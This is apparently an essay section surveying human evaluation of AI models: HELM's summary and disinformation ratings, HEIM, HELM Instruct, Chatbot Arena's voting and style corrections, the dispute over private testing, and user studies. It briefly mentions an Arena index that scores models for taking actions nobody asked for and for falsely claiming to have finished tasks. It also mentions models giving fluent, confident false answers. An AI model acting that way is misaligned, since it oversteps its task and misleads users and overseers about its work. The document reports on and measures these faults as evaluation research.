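Tau is negative only for faithfulness on XSUM, at −0.27. If there are no ties, ROUGE-L and the raters put about 37% of pairs in the same order, less than the 50% expected by chance. For relevance on CNN/DailyMail, the share was 86%. In each row of the table, ROUGE-L's rankings match the raters' more closely on the dataset whose references the raters liked better.

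Four other automatic metrics that also rely on references had the same problem. Their values for faithfulness on XSUM ran from −0.23 to −0.08, so a more sophisticated formula did not make up for a poor reference. Even on CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L scored Pegasus and Brio higher relative to the general language models than the raters did. It was more useful for comparing the general models with each other, where a lead of more than 0.05 usually meant better human ratings.

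These findings cast doubt on how the HELM team selected its six models. A model that writes faithful summaries unlike the references has little chance of being selected by ROUGE-2, and this seems to be why the instruction-trained version of curie, one of OpenAI's smaller models, was left out. Zhang and colleagues had raters judge it under the same conditions as the six, with five examples in the prompt. On XSUM, its faithfulness was 0.85, while the six ranged from 0.63 to 0.77. Its summaries there were less coherent and less relevant than those of the six, but the model would still interest anyone who cares most about factual accuracy. The HELM team rated this model only in the zero-shot part of the study, which it had added as a one-off analysis.

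Larger models had also scored higher on ROUGE-2. The raters' scores depended much less on size and much more on whether a model had been trained to follow instructions. The smallest instruction-trained model, with an estimated 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), scored 4.02 for coherence on CNN/DailyMail when given no examples. The original davinci, which is 500 times larger, scored 2.65.

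Because the six models came from the top of the ROUGE ranking, the human ratings couldn't show which models ROUGE had wrongly placed at the bottom. Replacing a few of the six with low-scoring models would have tested the metric better at the same cost. In defence of the selection, Liang and colleagues note that the six also tended to be among the most accurate models on other scenarios.

### A comparison with freelance writers

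The references were so poor that a model could beat them without matching a competent human writer, so Zhang and colleagues commissioned better summaries. They hired six freelance writers through Upwork, choosing those who had done best in a trial round of five articles. All six had experience with texts such as blog posts or product descriptions. The writers covered 50 articles from each dataset. Three writers summarized each article, each in about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. Each summary took 12 to 15 minutes and paid $4.

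Mechanical Turk workers rated 100 of these summaries on the same three qualities as before. The writers' summaries scored 0.93 for faithfulness, 4.39 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance. Zero-shot summaries by text-davinci-002 had averaged 0.98, 4.26 and 4.40 across the two datasets. Both sets scored well above the original reference summaries.

Zhang and colleagues also used the freelance writers' summaries to test whether poor references caused ROUGE's failure on XSUM. When they recalculated ROUGE-L with these summaries as references, its correlation with faithfulness went from negative to clearly positive. The formula and the models' outputs were unchanged, so the quality of the references accounts for much of the failure. Fixing the references is expensive because someone has to write a good summary of every article. Zhang and colleagues call their test an initial study.

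Zhang and colleagues then compared the writers directly with text-davinci-002. Raters tend to react to length, so the two sets of summaries had to be equally long. The model regularly exceeded word limits, so the researchers had to ask it for 25 words to get about 50. Six raters, one of whom had also written summaries for the study, each saw the same 100 pairs without knowing which summary came from the model. For each pair, they chose the summary they preferred overall and the one that contained more facts, or called the two equal.

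Overall, the raters liked the model's and the writers' summaries equally well. The writers rephrased and condensed the articles, while the model mostly copied. The passages the model copied word for word averaged 12.1 words, against 2.07 for the writers. The raters found the more heavily rephrased summaries more informative only 51.1% of the time, although Zhang and colleagues had expected the writers' rephrasing and condensing to fit in more information.

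The result was even, but the raters disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32 for the number of facts and only 0.07, barely better than chance, for overall preference. The figure for facts may overstate agreement, because Zhang and colleagues had rejected candidates whose answers to trial questions about informativeness differed too much from the researchers' own.

Low agreement can mean that raters answer carelessly or have different tastes. Zhang and colleagues think the disagreement comes from taste, because individual raters consistently leaned towards either the writers' summaries or the model's. If they are right, hiring more raters would give a more precise estimate of how many people prefer each style, but would not establish which summary is better. They suggest testing summaries within a specific application, where it is clearer what readers need.

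The rater who had also written summaries rephrased heavily in their own writing but preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people may want different things from a summary when they read than when they write. But with only one person judging 100 pairs, 57% is too close to an even split to be strong evidence.

### Ratings of disinformation

The later journal version of the HELM paper omits the summary ratings and keeps only the human evaluation of disinformation. For that evaluation, models wrote headlines supporting a given thesis and posts encouraging a particular group to act in a certain way.

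Raters scored each headline from 1 to 5 for how well it supported the thesis and for how much it looked like a real headline. They scored each post from −1 to 1, separately, for its style and for whether it addressed the intended audience, served the intended goal and was divisive. They also marked each post as not hostile (0), covertly hostile (1) or overtly hostile (2).

Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each text. The team hid two "secret words" in the instructions and asked workers to report them, which showed whether they had read that far. It also warned workers that a computer had written the texts, which might be false or offensive. Team members took 11 minutes on average when they tried the task themselves. They gave workers twice as long and paid $5.50 per task.

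Headlines from all six models averaged above 3 for support of the thesis. text-davinci-002 scored 4.22, significantly better than most of the others. Four of the six models also scored above 4 for style, but GLM scored only 1.27 because it often kept writing after the headline should have ended. A user could fix that by cutting off the extra text, so the low score reflects a formatting fault more than an inability to write headlines.

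The raters' scores distinguished the models less clearly on the posts. All six models averaged between −0.06 and 0.36 on whether a post addressed its intended audience, scores varied widely from text to text, and no model was significantly better than the rest. The models did somewhat better at serving the intended goal. On average, no model's posts reached even the "covertly hostile" level.

Liang and colleagues' text and table differ on which six models these were. The text lists Cohere xlarge, which was also rated for summarization, but the table lists a smaller version of OPT instead. Liang and colleagues do not explain the change. One possible reason is that Cohere's models produced nearly identical texts each time, according to an automatic measure of variety, which would have left raters little to compare. If the table is right, people rated outputs from nine of the 30 models, counting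 the two curie models used for zero-shot summaries. In that case, only five of the nine were rated on both tasks.

The main caveat is that the raters were crowd workers, not experts on disinformation. Liang and colleagues warn that these raters may have overestimated how useful the texts would be, since trained raters might spot subtler flaws. They add that people who run disinformation campaigns could get better texts by training a model further or writing more elaborate prompts. On balance, they recommend treating the results as a lower bound on the risk. The results are a lower bound only if those improvements outweigh any overestimate by the raters, and the study measured neither. It also did not test whether the texts would persuade anyone. Liang and colleagues call for trained raters and studies with real users.

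### HEIM, where people rated every model

*Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) applied HELM's design to models that generate images from text. Its benchmark, HEIM, tests 26 models on 62 scenarios and covers 12 qualities, or "aspects". Five of HEIM's 25 metrics are human ratings, and people rated images from all 26 models.

| Quality | What raters judged | Scale |
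|---|---|---|
| Alignment | how well the image matches the description | 1 to 5 |
| Photorealism | whether it looks like a real photo or an AI-generated one | 1 to 5 |
| Subject clarity | whether it is clear who or what the subject is | yes, no or hard to tell |
| Aesthetics | how pleasing the image is | 1 to 5 |
| Originality | how original it is, given the description | 1 to 5 |

At least five Mechanical Turk workers rated each image, compared with three per summary in HELM, and they saw at least 100 images for each aspect. Each point on a scale had a written description. For originality, the lowest point meant that the rater had seen such images so often that it had become tiresome, and the highest was "extremely creative and out of this world". Such descriptions help raters use a scale in the same way, although they can still disagree about what is tiresome.

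Lee and colleagues paid $0.02 per answer and spent $13,433.55, enough for at most about 670,000 answers. HELM had only about 23,400 summary ratings, but judging a picture is much quicker than reading an article and checking a summary against it. Lee and colleagues based the price on a wage of $16 an hour, which allows 4.5 seconds per answer. That may be enough to see whether a picture shows a dog, but it leaves little time to count objects or look for distorted hands.

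For photorealism, raters judged real photographs along with the generated images. The real photographs averaged 4.48 out of 5, and no model scored above 3. Without the real photographs, a score near 3 could have meant either that the images were poor or that the raters were strict. HELM's reference summaries should have provided a similar baseline, but they were too poor.

Human ratings also helped to measure qualities that HELM measured only with programs. HELM has no robustness scores for summaries, but people can rate how well an image fits its description without a stored reference. Lee and colleagues could therefore add typing errors to the descriptions and check whether alignment ratings fell. About half of the models lost points, but none lost more than 0.2. Translating the descriptions made a bigger difference. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had the best alignment rating for English descriptions,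 4.44, but lost 0.16 points in Spanish, 0.54 in Chinese and 2.64 in Hindi.

Lee and colleagues compared three of the human ratings with automatic scores for the same qualities. CLIPScore, which uses a model to estimate how well an image matches a text, had a correlation of 0.42 with human ratings of alignment. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which statistically compares generated images with real ones, had a correlation of 0.59 with ratings of photorealism. A program that predicts how attractive an image is had a correlation of 0.39 with ratings of aesthetics. They call these correlations weak and conclude that research on image generators needs human ratings.

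Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, Dreamlike Diffusion 1.0 and Openjourney, which their developers had trained further on attractive images, scored highest on the automatic measures of aesthetics. But the raters preferred Promptist, a system that rewrites the user's description before passing it to an image generator.

A low correlation between an automatic score and human ratings can come from a flawed score or from noisy ratings. Lee and colleagues report high agreement among raters on alignment, photorealism and subject clarity, so the 0.42 correlation for alignment probably reflects weaknesses in CLIPScore. They expect opinions to vary more on aesthetics and originality, and do not draw strong conclusions from these two ratings alone. They add that artists or legal experts might judge differently from the general public. Experts would matter most for originality, which in HEIM includes avoiding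 copyright infringement, because a crowd worker can say whether an image feels fresh but is unlikely to know whether it closely copies a picture from the training data.

HEIM computes most of its metrics automatically, including all those for bias and toxicity. *EVALALIGN* (2024), which proposes an automatic alternative for judging generated images, still criticizes HEIM for relying so heavily on human labour that research groups with small budgets can hardly use it.

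## Ratings on several criteria and votes for the better answer

Raters can check a news summary against its article, but many requests to chat models, such as "How do you make a good campfire?", come with no source text and have no single right answer. HELM Instruct, which Stanford released in February 2024, has raters score each answer on five criteria. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023 and is now called Arena, asks visitors which of two answers is better.

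### Five scores for each answer

*HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Cohere model's reply to the campfire question. The model said that there are many ways to make a good campfire and that the type of wood, the size of the fire and its location are important. The reply is short, clear and harmless, but it doesn't explain how to make a fire. To keep such strengths and weaknesses apart, raters judge each reply's helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness through five multiple-choice questions, whose options are scored from 1 to 5.

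The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and Cohere's Command-Xlarge-Beta. The instructions came from seven scenarios, six taken from the AlpacaEval test and one made up of popular ChatGPT prompts on subjects such as health and marketing. Each scenario had at most 100 instructions, so the four models produced at most 2,800 answers.

Two crowds and two LLM judges scored every answer. One crowd consisted of 16 Mechanical Turk workers, and the company Scale AI recruited and managed the other. The LLM judges were GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Each crowd gave two ratings per answer. On Mechanical Turk, the two ratings together cost $0.76 plus fees.

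The team chose its Mechanical Turk workers from 19 who had done well in an earlier study. It had them rate 17 examples that it had already scored, and kept the workers with a "tolerant accuracy" (the share of their scores within one point of the team's) above 0.85.

This test is good at catching careless workers. If the team's scores were spread evenly over the scale, someone who clicked at random would have a tolerant accuracy of about 0.52. But a worker who scored every answer one point too low would get a perfect 1.0. Two workers could both pass even if one gave an answer 2 and the other gave it 4, so the screening does little to make raters use the scale the same way. The team also monitored the workers and gave them personal feedback. Scale screened its workers with the same 17 examples and later hid test items in their work.

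The separate scores showed differences that a single ranking would have hidden. GPT-4 had the highest score in 10 of the 20 combinations of criterion and evaluator. Claude v1.3 scored highest for understandability and harmlessness, though often by a narrow margin. Many models came close to full marks for understandability, while scores were lowest for helpfulness and conciseness.

### Why averages agree better than single scores

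The evaluators often disagreed about individual answers. With all criteria combined, the correlation between two evaluators' scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.66 with those of the Mechanical Turk workers and at 0.56 with those of Scale's workers. Claude's correlations with the same two groups were 0.50 and 0.48.

The LLM judges and the crowds disagreed most on conciseness and understandability. The judges gave most answers 5 out of 5 for understandability, which left little variation to compare with the human scores. Both judges scored conciseness more harshly than the crowds did. Scoring every answer lower by the same amount would not reduce the correlation with the crowds' scores, so the judges and the crowds probably also disagreed about which answers were too long.

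Agreement was much higher when Zhang, Mai and colleagues averaged the scores within each scenario before comparing them. GPT-4's correlation rose to 0.85 with the Mechanical Turk workers and 0.90 with Scale's. Averaging probably helps because evaluators' errors on individual answers partly cancel out, while real differences between groups of answers remain.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 10% of the variance in each evaluator's scores comes from real differences between groups of answers, 50% from real differences between answers within a group, and 40% from errors that the two evaluators make independently. On single answers, their correlation is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. If each group has 100 answers, averaging leaves the first part unchanged and divides the other two by 100:

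correlation of averages = (0.1 + 0.005) / (0.1 + 0.005 + 0.004) = 0.96

Neither evaluator has become better at judging an answer. If the groups did not really differ, the first part would be zero and the correlation would stay at about 0.56 no matter how many answers each average included.

Zhang, Mai and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can replace human raters fairly well when results are averaged over hundreds of examples, but is less reliable on single answers. A developer could therefore use it to compare average scores, but should be wary of using it to find bad answers. Even average scores can be off, because averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as one toward a particular model's style, and GPT-4's own answers were among those it rated. The high correlations also come from only seven scenarios and four models, so they might not hold for a new model that writes differently.

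### One vote between two answers

A visitor to Arena types any request and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they chose votes over scores because it is hard to get many different users to apply the same rubric. They provided no set prompts so that requests would resemble real use. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes.

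Arena turns these votes into a ranking using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It assigns each language model a strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

For example, if a is 1.0 and b is 0.5, A has a 62% chance of winning a vote against B. A third model with a strength of 0 would have a 27% chance against A, and the formula gives this figure even if voters have never compared the two. The software calculates the strengths that best fit all the votes, then rescales them for the leaderboard. Unlike the mean win rate in the first HELM, this method accounts for how strong each model's opponents were.

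The scores have no natural zero because the formula uses only the differences between models' strengths. Adding 1 to every model's strength would leave all the predictions unchanged.

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students rejudge 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students used a search engine to check facts. They agreed with the users 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

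These percentages are less impressive than they look because GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than its opponent in both match-ups. Against Llama, it won 81.2% of the users' votes and 89.4% of one student's. Ignoring ties, two people who voted at these rates without reading the answers would agree about 75% of the time, while this student and the users agreed on 72.8% of the battles. By the same calculation, agreement in the other three comparisons between users and students was 5 to 12 points above chance. The users picked the right winner overall, but the test provides little evidence about votes on closely matched models, where a leaderboard most needs them to be reliable.

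A single strength also hides differences between tasks. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using an LLM judge in place of users. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but 53.3% on film recommendations. It would win 75% if requests were split evenly between these two topics, but 58% if 90% of them were about films. Arena's ranking thus depends on what its visitors ask, and Chiang and colleagues expected those visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. Separate rankings by topic reduce this problem, but each vote still combines accuracy, clarity, tone and everything else the voter noticed.

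### How much length and style count

By the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked surprisingly high on Arena, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that ran the site, traced part of this to the way the models wrote. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the correction, which adds style to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length alone, it becomes:

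P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a − g × d))

Here d is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, and g is the weight of length, which the software estimates from the votes. If A's answer has 300 tokens and B's has 100, d is 0.5. If g were 1, A would then win 62% of votes even if the models were equally strong. Dividing by the sum makes 20 extra tokens matter much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one.

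The full correction also covers headers, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, went further in trying to separate biases from quality. In their system, a model's rating in a particular comparison has three parts:

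rating = base rating + adjustment for the task + effects of length, tone and other features

The feature effects are the same for all models, while each model has its own base rating and task adjustments. On a public set of Arena votes, length was worth about 41 rating points on average, a large effect given that only 50 points separated the first model from the tenth. Voters also preferred answers that were easier to read (11 points) and less formal (15 points). Whether an answer appeared on the left or the right made almost no difference. LLM judges rewarded length slightly more than people did.

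Polyrating also makes a model's ratings on different tasks comparable. Arena's method fits each task separately, so all the ratings on one task could rise by 40 points without changing any prediction. To fix the scale, Arena gave Mixtral-8x7B a rating of 1114 on every task. But Mixtral was weak in Chinese, so 97 of 114 models appeared better at Chinese prompts than at prompts in general. Polyrating assumes that a model's rating on each task is close to its overall rating unless the votes show otherwise. It found that only 67 models were better at Chinese prompts, and the difference was significant only for models from Chinese developers.

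Neither method can establish that a preference for longer answers is a bias. Some answers are long because they explain more, and correcting for length removes part of that real advantage. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomized trials, in which researchers could vary an answer's length while keeping its content the same. Until such trials are done, the corrected ranking is best read alongside the uncorrected one, because it estimates only which model would win if both answers looked alike.

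### The dispute over private testing

Developers have good reason to aim for votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it released publicly. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the public version to the site.

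In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the problem went beyond one model. They examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models and found that some developers tested many private variants of a model at once and could publish only the best one's score. Meta had tested 27 variants in the run-up to Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

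Publishing only the best score inflates it because every score depends partly on luck. If ten variants are equally good and their scores have a standard error of 10 points, the best score will be about 15 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests much larger gains, but they describe its result both as about 100 points from ten variants and as about 50 points from 20, which are hard to reconcile.

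They also ran a test on the site itself by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. It called the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrary. It estimated that a developer that tested 50 variants would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in. It also rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

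A developer who tests several variants and chooses the one with the best score exploits noise in the scores. Arena is right that new votes on the released model correct this error over time, but they don't remove real differences in how much voters like each variant. Arena sees choosing the variant voters prefer as a benefit, because testing helps developers find their best model. That holds only if the variant that wins the most votes is also the most useful one, and Meta's customized entry gives reason to doubt this.

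Private testing also gives developers more user prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gains on other tasks were limited, which suggests that the Arena data improved the model's appeal to Arena's users more than its general ability. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an LLM judge, so the experiment did not measure human votes.

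Another disagreement was mostly about definitions. Arena objected that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8% when it was really 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. They list models with public weights but more restrictive licences separately, at 29.7%, which brings the total to 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues called for Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit the number of variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena accepted neither demand. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. It also promised to mark the models it had retired, after Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had dropped out of the comparisons without notice.

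### Arena in late 2026

The site changed its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users. By the middle of the year it had more than 10 million, and users had cast over 82 million votes in total, far more than any study with paid raters has collected.

Arena also earns money from developers whose models it ranks. In September 2025, LMArena began selling detailed evaluations to companies, including these developers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion. The public casts the votes, but the company decides which models appear and how often, so its income from developers makes the openness that Singh and colleagues asked for more important.

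The differences at the top of the text ranking are small. For the week of November 16 to 22, 2026, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520, a gap within the margin of error. Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1503, and only two points separated seventh place from tenth. A buyer would learn little from these differences in rank, especially since a model's style can change its score by far more than two points.

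Arena no longer relies only on preference votes. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) describes new measures of factual accuracy and how well models carry out tasks as agents, along with an Alignment Index. The index covers whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely claims to have finished a task, IT之家 reports in *短短10个月几乎翻倍* (2026). A user who compares two polished answers could easily miss all three faults. By scoring them separately, Arena has moved closer to HELM Instruct's approach.

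### Whether separate scores solve the problem

Giving raters separate criteria doesn't ensure that they notice more. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance* (2025), had crowd workers, experts and LLM judges compare answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors fared better than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then had the evaluators judge several qualities separately and calculated a ranking for each. This considerably improved the LLM judges' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of the crowd workers, who can't mark down a false statement under any criterion if they don't know it is false.

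HELM Instruct has no separate criterion for factual accuracy, although Zhang, Mai and colleagues use accuracy to argue for absolute ratings. They note that GPT-4's Arena score of 1162 shows that it beats weaker models, but not whether it makes things up 1% or 50% of the time. This criticism of votes is fair, and Dekoninck and colleagues likewise concede that if all models did badly on a task, no system based only on preferences could show it. But HELM Instruct's five scores would not reveal the rate of invented facts either, because someone has to check the facts to measure it.

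Votes are quicker to give than five separate scores, but they don't necessarily produce more agreement. In the earlier comparison of news summaries by freelance writers and a model, raters' overall preferences agreed barely more than they would by chance. *DSArena* (2026), a site for comparing AI-written data analyses, asks voters for the reasons behind their choice as well as the vote itself, which gives researchers some idea of which qualities decided it.

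### Standards that rise over time

Another weakness of absolute ratings is that people's standards change. Arena's "both are bad" button can be used to measure this because, unlike a vote for one model, it records whether the answers were good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time.

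For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across 14 pairs that users judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it increased in every pair. Votes for the better answer were much more stable. Among the 2024 votes that favored one model over the other, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

The rise remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, so harder questions do not explain it. A change in who was voting does not explain it either. The same voters, whom the researchers identified by internet address, became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Better models had most likely raised everyone's expectations. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes hardly changed, from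 19.4% to 20.6%, although the average model had improved enough to have an expected score of about 78% against the average model of May 2023.

HELM Instruct gives its raters a written description of each score, which may slow such a drift, but nobody has measured the drift there. If it does happen, a new model that gets a 4 for helpfulness in 2026 may be better than one that got a 4 in 2024. A new model might even score lower than an old one despite giving better answers.

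Unchanged models can serve as a reference for measuring drift. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from other pairs of models and subtracted it from each model's own results, which cut the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Ratings on several criteria could be corrected similarly. Zhang, Mai and colleagues published all the answers and scores from HELM Instruct, so a team repeating the study could include some of the 2024 answers among the new ones and measure how much lower today's raters score them.

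## Testing models with people who use them

A rater judges a finished answer, but a user has to decide what to ask, make sense of the reply, perhaps ask again, and then do something with the result. The work can fail at any of these steps even if the model can answer correctly. Liang and colleagues named user experience as a missing metric because models increasingly serve as user interfaces, and they pointed to a then-forthcoming study of people using models from the same Stanford group.

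### What a user can report that a rater cannot

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) sets out a framework called HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation). It classifies measurements by whether they look at the final output or the process, whether they take the view of an outsider or the user, and whether they assess quality, such as accuracy, or preference, such as enjoyment. Of the eight possible combinations, an ordinary benchmark covers one, an outsider's judgment of the quality of the output.

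Crowd workers used four models on five tasks:

| Task | Workers | What they did with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Social dialogue | 189 | chatted about an everyday situation |
| Question answering | 342 | answered multiple-choice questions, half of them with the model's help |
| Crossword puzzles | 350 | worked on a puzzle for about half an hour |
| Summarization | 39 | corrected the model's summaries of ten news articles |
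| Metaphors | 32 | wrote as many metaphorical sentences as they could in ten minutes |

Two of the models, OpenAI's TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage, were trained to follow instructions, while OpenAI's original davinci and AI21 Labs' Jumbo were not. Each task used the same interface for all models, and the software recorded what users typed and clicked, producing 1,015 records of whole sessions.

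### When the best model alone was not the best to work with

The questions came from MMLU, the multiple-choice collection that HELM also uses. As expected, users did best overall with TextDavinci, getting 69% right, compared with between 48% and 54% with the other models. Within single subjects, the models' ranking with users sometimes differed from their ranking alone. TextBabbage was the worst of the four at answering nutrition questions alone, but its users did as well as TextDavinci's and better than the rest. On US foreign policy, davinci was the best model alone and Jumbo the worst, yet people did better with Jumbo.

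Mina Lee and colleagues say that such reversals were in the minority. The reversals are also weak evidence, because with only six questions per subject, one more right answer raises a model's own score by about 17 points.

In the summarization task, outside raters checked whether the models' summaries were consistent with the articles, while the users had to turn the same kind of summaries into good ones.

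| Model | Consistent, according to raters | Edits by users (words) | Helpfulness, according to users (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 65% | 12.4 | 4.20 |
| TextBabbage | 89% | 16.3 | 3.40 |
| davinci | 57% | 14.2 | 3.80 |
| Jumbo | 56% | 15.1 | 3.30 |

Raters scored TextBabbage's summaries well above the other models', but its users had to make the most corrections. It copied much longer passages from the articles than the other models did, which makes a summary consistent with the article but not necessarily good. The software added each corrected summary to the next prompt as an example. As the session went on, users had to edit TextDavinci's summaries less and TextBabbage's more, a change that raters can't see when they judge one summary at a time.

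Users' impressions could mislead too. Crossword solvers found TextDavinci significantly more helpful than the other models on all five puzzles, but it significantly improved their accuracy on only one. On another puzzle, people did worse with either instruction-trained model. Mina Lee and colleagues suspect that users mistook fluent, confident errors for help. For instance, TextBabbage gave one player the false answer that the United States had won the 2018 World Cup.

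### Medical advice and laboratory work

All four models predate ChatGPT. Developers have since trained models for conversation, and Mina Lee and colleagues speculated that this had partly closed the gap between how well a model performs alone and how well people perform when using it. But a later medical trial from Oxford found a very large gap.

In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source.

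When the models received the descriptions directly, they identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms when describing the case, and some did not take up a correct suggestion from the model. Neither scores on medical question sets nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

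A trial in biology also found less benefit than test scores had suggested. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The research organization Active Site then recruited 153 novices for eight weeks of laboratory work and gave a random half access to language models, while the rest had only the internet. METR (2026) reports that the models seemed to help with individual steps but did not significantly raise the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The trial was small enough that it could have missed a moderate benefit. The result may also be partly due to people not using everything the models offered. A photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault, but 40% of participants never uploaded an image.

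### Satisfaction and expectations

Asking users how satisfied they were is much simpler than measuring what they achieved. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these ratings depend on what people have heard about a model beforehand.

Each of the study's 162 participants used one of six GPT or Claude models. First they saw a page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of participants, a better model for another third, and a weaker model for the rest. A participant working with GPT-3.5 might therefore believe it was GPT-5. Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, draft a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

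Before the three tasks, participants who expected too much rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected too little rated it at 4.79. Afterward the groups' ratings were closer, but a gap remained. The remaining gap is striking because the group with inflated expectations had weaker models on average, since the best model in a family can't be presented as a better one.

The model's real capability affected the quality of the finished work, as graded by GPT-5, but the description made no detectable difference. The quality of a participant's work did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Its standardized coefficients on two rating scales were −0.01 and 0.11, where 0 means no relation. The coefficients were larger for whether the model had met expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and for how much more capable the participant felt (0.47 and 0.36).

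These coefficients deserve some caution. GPT-5's grades correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better, and noisy grades can make a real relation hard to detect. Asking whether a model met expectations is also close to asking whether the user's opinion of it has changed. The evidence for the description's effect is stronger because the researchers assigned the description at random.

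Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to preference votes such as Arena's, but their experiment didn't test such votes. Their participants believed they knew which model they were using, while Arena's voters don't. The findings apply more directly to satisfaction surveys and ratings inside a product. Anonymity keeps a model's reputation from influencing votes only if voters can't recognize the model by its style.

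Satisfaction therefore measures users' experience relative to their expectations. It may still help a company that wants to know whether customers are disappointed. To compare models by satisfaction, evaluators need to either hide the model's identity or measure expectations first and adjust for them, as Morabito and colleagues propose. They also need to measure what users achieved, as the crossword players' misplaced confidence shows.

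### Simulated users

Instead of recruiting people, evaluators can have a second language model play the user. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tests this idea against 909 conversations in which real people worked with a model on mathematics problems or documents. The best simulators received a profile of the person they imitated, including background and writing style. Their ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human judgments on both tasks.

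*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It compared simulated customers with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on a test of AI agents for online retail. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulation underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. It was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

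The two findings can both be right, because simulators can get the ranking roughly right and still get the success rate wrong. A benchmark that reports how often users succeed needs an accurate rate. Mina Lee and colleagues advise researchers to test with real people at least once, to learn which cheaper measures track the results from those tests.

### Cost, speed and sample size

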